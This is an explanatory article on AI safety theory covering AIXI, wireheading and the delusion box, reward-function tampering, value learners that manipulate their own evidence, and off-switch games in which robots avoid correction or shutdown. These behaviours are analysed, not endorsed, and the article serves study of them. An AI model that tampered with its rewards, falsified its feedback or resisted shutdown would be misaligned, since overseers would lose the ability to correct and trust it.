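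A dispute over definitions may have no single right answer. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a proposed definition of an inexact term can only be more or less satisfactory for scientific purposes. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows Wang in adopting this standard. Legg and Hutter's definition is exact and lets researchers prove theorems, but unlike ARC, it doesn't provide a test that anyone can run.

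### How Google DeepMind uses the measure now

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. It places both on the scale of universal intelligence, with AIXI at the top.

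Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal". They never calculate it or say what score would count as AGI or ASI. To make ASI concrete, they describe a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They use the measure to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum that extends well past humans. Because the order of agents can depend so much on the reference machine, the measure supports the idea of an upper limit better than any particular ranking below it.

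They acknowledge several problems with the theory. One is that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. This also lets the agents reason about others like themselves.

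Genewein and colleagues also accept that average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that have to be useful in this one. They suggest one could restrict the tasks to those "of current and future human interest", but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. A softer option is to choose a reference machine on which the interesting tasks have short programs, and they concede that this choice may matter in practice. Either way, someone has to decide which goals count before the measure can rank any agents.

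## Where an agent reads its objective

AIXI reads its objective from a reward signal, but an agent could predict and plan equally well with an objective from another source. Researchers have compared several such agents in theory, largely because a capable agent might find it easier to falsify a reward signal than to earn the reward.

### Four decision rules

Suppose four agents have the same beliefs and the same ability to plan. Each chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

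Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) × score(*h*).

The sum runs over the complete histories *h* that might follow, and *P*(*h* | *a*) is the probability of *h* if the agent takes *a* now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agents differ only in how they score a history:

- A reward maximizer adds up the rewards it received, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ.
- An observation-utility agent applies a fixed function *U*(*h*) to its observations and actions.
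- A model-based agent infers from the history what happened in the world, and scores that. If *z* is a possible course of events, the score is Σ *P*(*z* | *h*)*u*(*z*).
- A value learner is uncertain which utility function is right, so it averages over the candidates. The score is Σ *P*(*U* | *h*)*U*(*h*), where *P*(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right one, given the history.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed the value learner. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed the model-based rule for agents that have to learn their model of the world.

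A warehouse robot might expect to put 60% of an afternoon's parcels in the right place if it shelves them. A counter reports the share correctly shelved, and its final reading is the robot's reward. The robot could instead rewire the counter to read 100% and shelve nothing. Shelving therefore has an expected value of 0.6, while rewiring gives a reward of 1 but has a true value of 0.

| Agent | Shelve parcels | Rewire counter | Choice |
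|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 0.6 | 1 | Rewire |
| Observation-utility agent that scores the reading | 0.6 | 1 | Rewire |
| Observation-utility agent that scores the reading, but gives 0 to any history that includes rewiring | 0.6 | 0 | Shelve |
| Model-based agent that scores parcels shelved | 0.6 | 0 | Shelve |
| Value learner, 90% sure that parcels matter and not the reading | 0.6 | 0.1 | Shelve |
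| Value learner, 30% sure that parcels matter and not the reading | 0.6 | 0.7 | Rewire |

The model-based agent does not treat a rewired counter as evidence about parcels, so it expects empty shelves if it rewires the counter. The value learner expects honest work to score 0.6 whichever candidate objective is right. Rewiring scores 0 if parcels matter and 1 if the reading matters, so a learner that is 90% sure about parcels values it at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It rewires the counter only if its confidence in parcels is below 40%.

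The reward maximizer has not misunderstood anything, because a reading of 1 really is better than 0.6 by its standard. (Training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a reward maximizer in this sense, since the system may end up with some other aim.)

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would falsify their observations if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and writes a small program for the box, which can change what the agent observes. The box stands for any means of falsifying observations, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

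Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents, each a variation on AIXI, and argued that three of them would use it.

*The reinforcement-learning agent* maximizes reward, so once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be the probability that the box exists, and suppose honest work earns an average of 0.6 per step. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when *p* passes 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 71%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident enough.

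*The goal-seeking agent* tries to reach a goal as early as possible, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so it can program the box to show it observations that meet the condition. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition takes three, a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough to make the box worth using.

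*The prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It will sometimes mispredict the real world, so it programs the box to send observations that are easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

*The knowledge-seeking agent* prefers observations that it considered unlikely, because they rule out the most hypotheses about the world. The box can only return what the agent's own program produces, so using it would teach the agent little about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argue that a version with full knowledge of its environment would not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

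They describe these results as statements with arguments, not theorems with proofs. Hibbard accepts that the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves the box alone but points out that its objective, which nobody could use to get parcels shelved, is very specialized.

A deluded agent may still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent that can already give itself the maximum reward can lose it only if its code is changed, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. It can still watch for threats because it has to falsify only the reward, not the rest of its observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations, so they face a conflict between using the delusion box and staying safe.

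### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker is an observation-utility agent whose utility function leaves out the agent's actions. Including the actions lets a designer penalize known forms of cheating, as in the third row of the warehouse table, but the designer has to list them. If the counter relies on a camera, the robot could hold up a photograph of full shelves. That history contains no rewiring, so the function gives it a score of 1, and the robot acts on this error as competently as it would on a correct instruction. Mennen (2012) objects more generally, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, that a function of the whole history still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what happens outside it.

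Hibbard's remedy is to apply the utility function to the agent's model of the world. He drew the idea from his own experience. His dogs were out of sight while he was writing, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about how they actually were, so he did not want to deceive himself about them.

In one of his two worked examples, a variable in the environment works like a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it is certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. The agent can also replace its observations with anything it likes, but the score depends on the real switch. Without seeing the switch it could only guess, and its average would fall to 0.5, so it does not alter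 its observations.

Here the agent values accurate observations only because they help it guess. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself. He also acknowledges that two examples do not prove a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

Hibbard's approach makes the objective depend on the agent's model. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function can't refer directly to parts of the finished model. It must contain a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and software that searches the model for something that fits. The description may fit nothing or several things. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, but he accepts that the method would fail in an arbitrary environment.

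The agent's model can also be wrong. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, the warehouse robot would rewire the counter, even though it cared only about parcels, if it gave more than a 60% chance to the theory that setting the counter to 100% would put every parcel in its place.

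### Tampering with the reward function

An agent can also change the program that scores its observations, rather than the observations themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two. The delusion box falsifies the reward function's inputs, while reward function tampering changes the function itself or interferes with the feedback meant to correct it.

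Their main example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, so the intended reward is 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. By mistake, the reward program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the two reward settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

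A standard reward maximizer sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds both to 1 and collects everything. If it brings in two rocks and a diamond, it records 3 points, but the intended score is −1.

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should score its plans with the reward function it has now. The gain from a future, more generous function then doesn't count. However, Everitt and colleagues show that the result depends on whether the agent considers how a change in the function would affect its later behaviour:

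- If it does, it sees that a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks. By its present function that would be a loss, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.
- If it doesn't, it plans as though its present function will control everything it does later. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the settings. The user corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds.

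An agent that ignores future changes can waste effort. It may push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then take them out to make room for diamonds once the user has corrected it. It also does less to protect a correct function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it.

Hibbard proved a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent will keep its utility function if the discount is constant, the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges each proposed change by the utility function it already has. The proof applies to any utility function, so an agent with a mistaken one will also keep it under these conditions.

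These guarantees also depend on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other parties can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Learning which utility function is right

A value learner can treat a correction as information instead of a threat. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone bringing a customer a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the customer is at work or at home, and the drone should update its utility function when it learns which.

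Everitt and colleagues describe an agent on the rocks-and-diamonds grid that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then pursues the right objective. They put cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the formal basis of Russell's "assistance games", in this category. Under assumptions like those for the other agents, such an agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. The designer usually wants this, but the agent might also interrogate the user by force.

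A poor evidence rule can give the agent an incentive to tamper with its own evidence. Suppose the warehouse robot starts out 90% sure that parcels matter, but it treats any message on the manager's screen as coming from the manager. It could type "only the counter matters" on that screen, which would reduce its confidence that parcels matter to 10%. Rewiring the counter would then be worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 from honest work. The robot can foresee this, and the value learner's rule scores each future with the probabilities the robot would have in that future, so the robot types the message. If its evidence rule distinguished its own typing from the manager's, it would stay 90% sure that parcels matter and keep shelving.

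True evidence can create the same incentive if the agent can change the facts. Suppose the drone succeeds 95% of the time at the customer's office but only half the time at her home. If it could send a false alarm that called her back to work, it would correctly conclude that the office was now the right destination, and its expected score would rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some kinds of agent have a reason to steer their own learning in this way, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues require a learning process to be "uninfluenceable", meaning that its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. One way to do this is to use the reward function that the user would have supplied if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going straight to the user and waiting.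 The agent then gains nothing by misleading the user, but someone has to choose the safe policy, and the agent has to predict what would have happened under it.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) let the agent treat its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function, and they restrict the actions it may take. Unlike the designer of an observation-utility agent, the designer of this agent doesn't have to list every form of tampering, because Everitt and Hutter define the restriction in terms of the agent's beliefs, but the protection then depends on those beliefs.

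### AIXI with other utility functions

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function over histories, partly for safety reasons. They cite an earlier argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense no matter how they administered its rewards, and suggest that alignment may call for a "modular and user-specifiable utility function".

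Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous. This means that as a history gets longer, the difference between the best and worst utility it could still end up with must shrink towards zero. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/*t* if the agent takes it at step *t*. Waiting one more step always increases the prize, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They show that an optimal policy always exists when the utility function is continuous.

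The designer also has to decide how to interpret a history that stops. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing observations after a while, and AIXI cannot exclude them all in advance. The designer can treat the missing observations as the agent's death or as the hypothesis's failure to predict what comes next.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at the first step counts for half its amount, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always acting safely is worth 1. If an early end means death, always taking the risk is worth

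2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3.

If an early end means only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, and the agent assumes the worst, each missing step counts as 1, the lowest possible reward in the example. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking the risk, raising it to 4/3, so taking the risk is now better than acting safely. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the death interpretation, but add that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

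Their function applies to actions and observations, so Mennen's complaint still holds for many such functions, though the designer can make the function as elaborate as they like. Once an agent's beliefs are fixed, all four scores in the list of decision rules assign one number to each history. Mathematically, reward maximizers, model-based agents and value learners are therefore special cases of observation-utility agents. In practice, they differ in what the designer has to write down, and so in which mistakes are likely.

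### The same rules with other ends

None of these designs restricts the agent to worthwhile ends. If the robot's task were to smash parcels and the counter reported the share smashed, every number in the warehouse table would stay the same. The model-based agent would still not rewire the counter, because its objective would be to have the parcels actually smashed. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition excludes some objectives about the infinite future, both good and bad.

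Value learning still depends on the designer's choices, even though the designer doesn't choose a single utility function. The designer chooses the candidate utility functions, their prior probabilities, and the rule by which evidence counts for one candidate over another. A candidate with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. If the only candidates favored different ways of smashing parcels, the agent would study its manager to learn which way to smash them.

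The evidence rule matters just as much. Suppose a robot considers shelving parcels and smashing them equally likely to be its objective, and then sees its manager smile at a neatly filled shelf. If its rule gives such a smile a probability of 80% when shelving is right and 20% when smashing is, its confidence in shelving rises to 80%. If those two numbers are swapped, the same smile lowers its confidence to 20%. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* notes that one can define the process linking evidence to reward functions in many ways.

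An agent can test its beliefs about the warehouse by checking its predictions, but it cannot test its evidence rule this way because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it never observes the intended reward function. The designer must therefore supply the rule. Designers often assume that the user pursues the intended task more or less rationally. This assumption does not cover feedback that the agent has corrupted, and if it is wrong in other ways, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. More data doesn't necessarily help. When the robot with the swapped numbers sees a second smile, its confidence in shelving falls to about 6%.

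## Russell's critique of the fixed objective

The designer of a value learner has to give it a rule about evidence but does not have to write down the objective. Russell thinks researchers should build advanced AI in roughly this way, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly.

Wiener raised this worry in 1960, when he warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call his wish an incomplete representation of what he wanted, which included food as well as gold.

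### The argument in steps

Russell's argument against the standard model runs as follows:

1. Outside artificial settings such as board games, people can rarely give a machine an objective that includes everything they care about.
2. The more capable the machine, the further it pursues the objective it has, and the more damage an omission does.
3. A capable machine will also resist correction, because it is less likely to achieve its objective if someone changes that objective or switches the machine off.

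One of Russell's examples is a program that recommends medical treatments. The preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all matter, and the designer does not know them in advance for each case. When AI researchers turned to probability theory in the 1980s, they still assumed that the machine knew the objective perfectly.

Russell's argument requires only a highly competent machine and a person who specifies an objective imperfectly. The third step does not assume that machines have an instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's explanation that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The argument also does not assume that a machine will invent goals of its own.

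Russell concludes that the standard model is "a mistake", despite its achievements. Defining intelligence as success at one's own objectives makes sense for people, but it isn't rational for people to deploy machines whose fixed objectives may well differ from their own.

### How an omission becomes a loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expressed the second step mathematically. In their main example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being, and the designer's utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designer tells the system to maximize only revenue plus engagement quality.

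Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the results are as follows.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

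A weak optimizer that stopped at the second row would look like a success, but a stronger one leaves the designer worse off than at the start, even though its own score keeps rising.

The loss is small here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows how much worse things can get when an omitted quantity can fall further. It makes these assumptions:

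- The person wants more of every quantity, and more of any quantity uses up a shared, limited resource.
- For any level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- The robot's objective increases with every quantity it mentions, leaves out at least one that the person cares about, and never changes.
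- The robot eventually raises its objective as far as it will go.

Whichever quantities the designer mentioned, the person's utility will fall to any given level or below if an omitted quantity can fall far enough. For instance, suppose there are two quantities, *x* and *y*, whose sum can be at most 0, and the person's utility is −*e*<sup>−*x*</sup> − *e*<sup>−*y*</sup>. At *x* = *y* = 0, the utility is −2. A robot that maximizes *x* alone will push *y* to its minimum. If that minimum is −3, utility ends at about −20, and if it is −10, utility ends at about −22,000.

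These assumptions are strong, since they require that everything the person values competes for one resource and that the robot optimizes to the very end. The theorem also does not establish how soon the damage begins, and leaving something out of the objective is harmless if the robot gains nothing by using it up. The theorem therefore supports the second step for powerful machines in a world of scarce resources, but not for every machine with an imperfect objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem's paper among works that discuss limiting a system's optimization power.

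Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two remedies. If the robot could keep every unmentioned quantity exactly as it found it, any gain on its objective would be a real gain, but it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The person could instead revise the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the quantities where extra resources would do most good. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. But the robot must also let the person revise its objective, and the third step of Russell's argument gives a reason to doubt that it will.

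### Three principles and the assistance game

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles for a new kind of machine:

- Its only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences.
- It is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

"Behaviour" covers requests, commands and choices, and also inaction and the things people have built.

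An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. In the simplest version, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, and the robot has to learn it from the person's actions. The person knows that the robot is learning and may act partly to teach it. For example, someone who wants help in the kitchen might chop the first carrot slowly, and the robot should interpret this as a lesson rather than a preference for slow chopping.

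Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the robot can reduce it. If a robot could never learn more about the reward, it could replace all the candidate reward functions with their average and behave like any standard agent with a fixed objective. Russell therefore sees the main difference between his model and the standard one as being that, in his, the machine gets information about preferences from people while it is running.

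### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small assistance game to study the third step. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot does not. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

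Suppose the robot believes that *U* is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Acting at once is then worth 10 on average. If the robot waits and the person decides correctly, she will allow the action only when *U* is positive. The probability of this is 60%, and *U* averages 30 in those cases, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot gains 8 by deferring because the person blocks the harmful cases, which have a probability of 40% and an average value of −20.

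Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the robot believes, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives if the person decides correctly. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The person's decision gives the robot information, and free information cannot lower the expected value of a good decision-maker's choice.

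People make mistakes, though. If the person decides wrongly with probability *q*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *q* and a bad one with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth

18(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 18 − 26*q*.

Waiting is worth more than 10 only when *q* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. When *q* is 0.5, her judgement is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth only 5. The case for deference is stronger in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, because the person in it errs mostly when little is at stake. Even so, they think a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

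The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In each row of the next table, the robot expects the action to be worth 10 on average.

| Robot's belief about *U* | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect decision-maker | Deferring is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Anywhere from −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 0.10 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | Never |

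A designer cannot solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less able to choose a worthwhile action, and this drawback grew with the number of available actions.

Later work dropped some of the special assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's stated preferences as signals. It, too, warns that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what an irrational person wants.

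### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when a programmer has made a mistake in them. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

In his example, the robot can take a risky action or a safe one. The safe action is worth 1. The risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is a fact about the person's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 if *θ* is 0 and 54 if *θ* is 1. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, even though it is uncertain about *θ*, as Russell recommends.

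In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and *θ* is 1, so the person gets −50. Even if the person got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey then considered a robot that a programmer has hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, switch it off, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch operates, because a faulty robot will then do so. If the designer gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, robots without the fault will shut down too, and the person will gain nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise have expected, the robot will still avoid the switch for a slight gain, such as being able to put the switch's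 parts to another use.

Carey concludes that an off switch is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on a flawless prior and reward model. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a dispute over whether deference based on uncertainty is a feature or a bug. Those who call it a feature argue that a robot with correct beliefs can serve people better by sometimes disobeying them, as the car with the toddler does. Carey does not deny this, but his examples concern robots with incorrect beliefs, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named misspecified models as a subject for further work.

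This is a serious objection to treating the off-switch theorem as a guarantee of safety. It does not support the standard model, because a machine with a fixed objective and the same sign error would do the same damage. One can also combine the two approaches. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a small set of utilities that are enough to make an agent accept correction in a one-round off-switch game where the agent has only partial information, though someone would still have to implement those utilities correctly.

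### When the robot has learned enough

Deference based on uncertainty may also be temporary. A robot that watches someone long enough could become nearly certain of her preferences, and the last row of the table shows that it would then have no reason to wait. If it thought she made any mistakes, it would prefer to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person may need an off switch even for a robot that knows what she wants, because she may know something about the world that the robot does not. The robot is then uncertain about the consequences of its action, so it still has a reason to let her decide. This counts against a reply that Russell's defenders can make, that a robot that knew what she wanted would do no harm by acting on it.

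That reply works as long as the robot's confidence is justified. A robot that is certain will decline to wait whether it is right or wrong, and a bystander may be unable to tell which it is. The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, gather information from them, and then decide whether to act. The robot's incentive to accept correction can therefore fail before it has learned anything.

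### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the first of Russell's principles. They describe much of AI alignment as "preferentist", a term that Smart and colleagues later took up. A preferentist holds some or all of these views:

- People roughly maximize a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Maximizing expected utility is the standard of rationality for people and machines.
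- A machine is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as well as it can.
- A machine is aligned with many people if it maximizes some aggregate of their preferences.

The first view matters to assistance games because the robot needs a model of how behaviour reveals preferences. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(*β* × its expected utility). The larger *β* is, the more reliably the person picks the best option. If one of two meals has an expected utility 1 higher than the other and *β* is 1, the person picks the better meal about 73% of the time.

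Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic, not random. People misjudge small probabilities, for example, and respond to how a question is framed. Learning a person's biases along with her preferences doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones that fit the same behaviour. One such explanation is that the person always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

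Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled ranking until they have to choose. Preferences also change over time and across contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and would have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

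Russell anticipated some of this. He notes that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. He also asks whether a machine should serve a person's 2022 preferences or her 2035 ones, and warns that it might gradually mould her into someone easier to satisfy. He treats these as open problems for research on preferences, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take such problems as reasons to aim at something else.

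Uncertainty about the objective remains just as useful under their alternative. People can describe the duties of a good assistant as incompletely as they describe their preferences, so a machine aligned with a role would also have to learn what the role requires. Tan Zhi-Xuan has since worked on assistance games, co-authoring a 2026 study of assistants that must decide when to ask for clarification.

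Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that no purely instrumental account of rational agency can solve how to align AI with moral values. They welcome Russell's proposal as a move away from instrumentalism, since his machine at least reasons about which ends to pursue. But it does so only by finding out what people want, and people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. Wright and Sparks think a machine should respond to reasons for having one end rather than another. They would not call a machine intelligent if it satisfied preferences very well but did not do what there was good reason to do.

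One criticism of Russell's account is that it leaves unclear what kind of uncertainty a machine needs, which a concern with reasons would explain. However, refusing to call a machine intelligent because it lacks this concern does not make it less capable. Designers would also need to tell the machine what counts as a reason, and they could make the same mistakes as in specifying a prior over preferences. People would also have less control over a machine that judges for itself which ends are good, since it may overrule them when they are right. The risk with Russell's machine is that it may help people pursue bad ends.

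### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, applied them to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant has to help a person build a house without seeing the person's blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

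An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. The researchers then separated prediction from action. They trained a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next moves, and used a search procedure to plan from these predictions.

Working with a simulated builder, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's own block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved the builder only four actions. Human participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one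 of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The results show that a machine can act usefully while uncertain which of an enormous number of goals is the right one. But every goal was a fixed blueprint, much simpler than most human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they leave applying it to language models for future work.

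*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that people express in ordinary language and may change during a conversation. It reports that explicitly tracking possible goals helped in three kinds of task.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, treats a conversation with a language model as an assistance game. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement in the result is worth the user's trouble.

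In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often acted without asking, because asking would have had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well and asked fewer clarifying questions when they reasoned for longer.

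Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results may not carry over to people. REVOIR also uses a language model to infer what a user might mean and to score how well each plan fits, and either step could introduce the kind of errors Carey described. Neither REVOIR nor AssistanceZero was tested on whether a highly capable agent would allow itself to be switched off.

### A new model or the old one?

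Russell presents his proposal as a change in the definition of AI, from machines that optimize a given objective to machines that are provably beneficial to people. Yet the robot in an assistance game is still a rational agent in the textbook sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their setting a "generalization" of the rational-agent paradigm, and Russell calls the standard model an extreme special case of the new one, the case where people can specify the objective completely and correctly.

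Russell changes whose objective counts and how the machine learns about it. A robot that treats a shutdown command as evidence of what people want behaves differently from one that treats it as an obstacle. But part of the objective is still fixed, because the robot is certain that its final goal is to satisfy human preferences. If someone tried to reprogram it to serve a company's profits instead, its present goal would give it a reason to resist, just as a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach.

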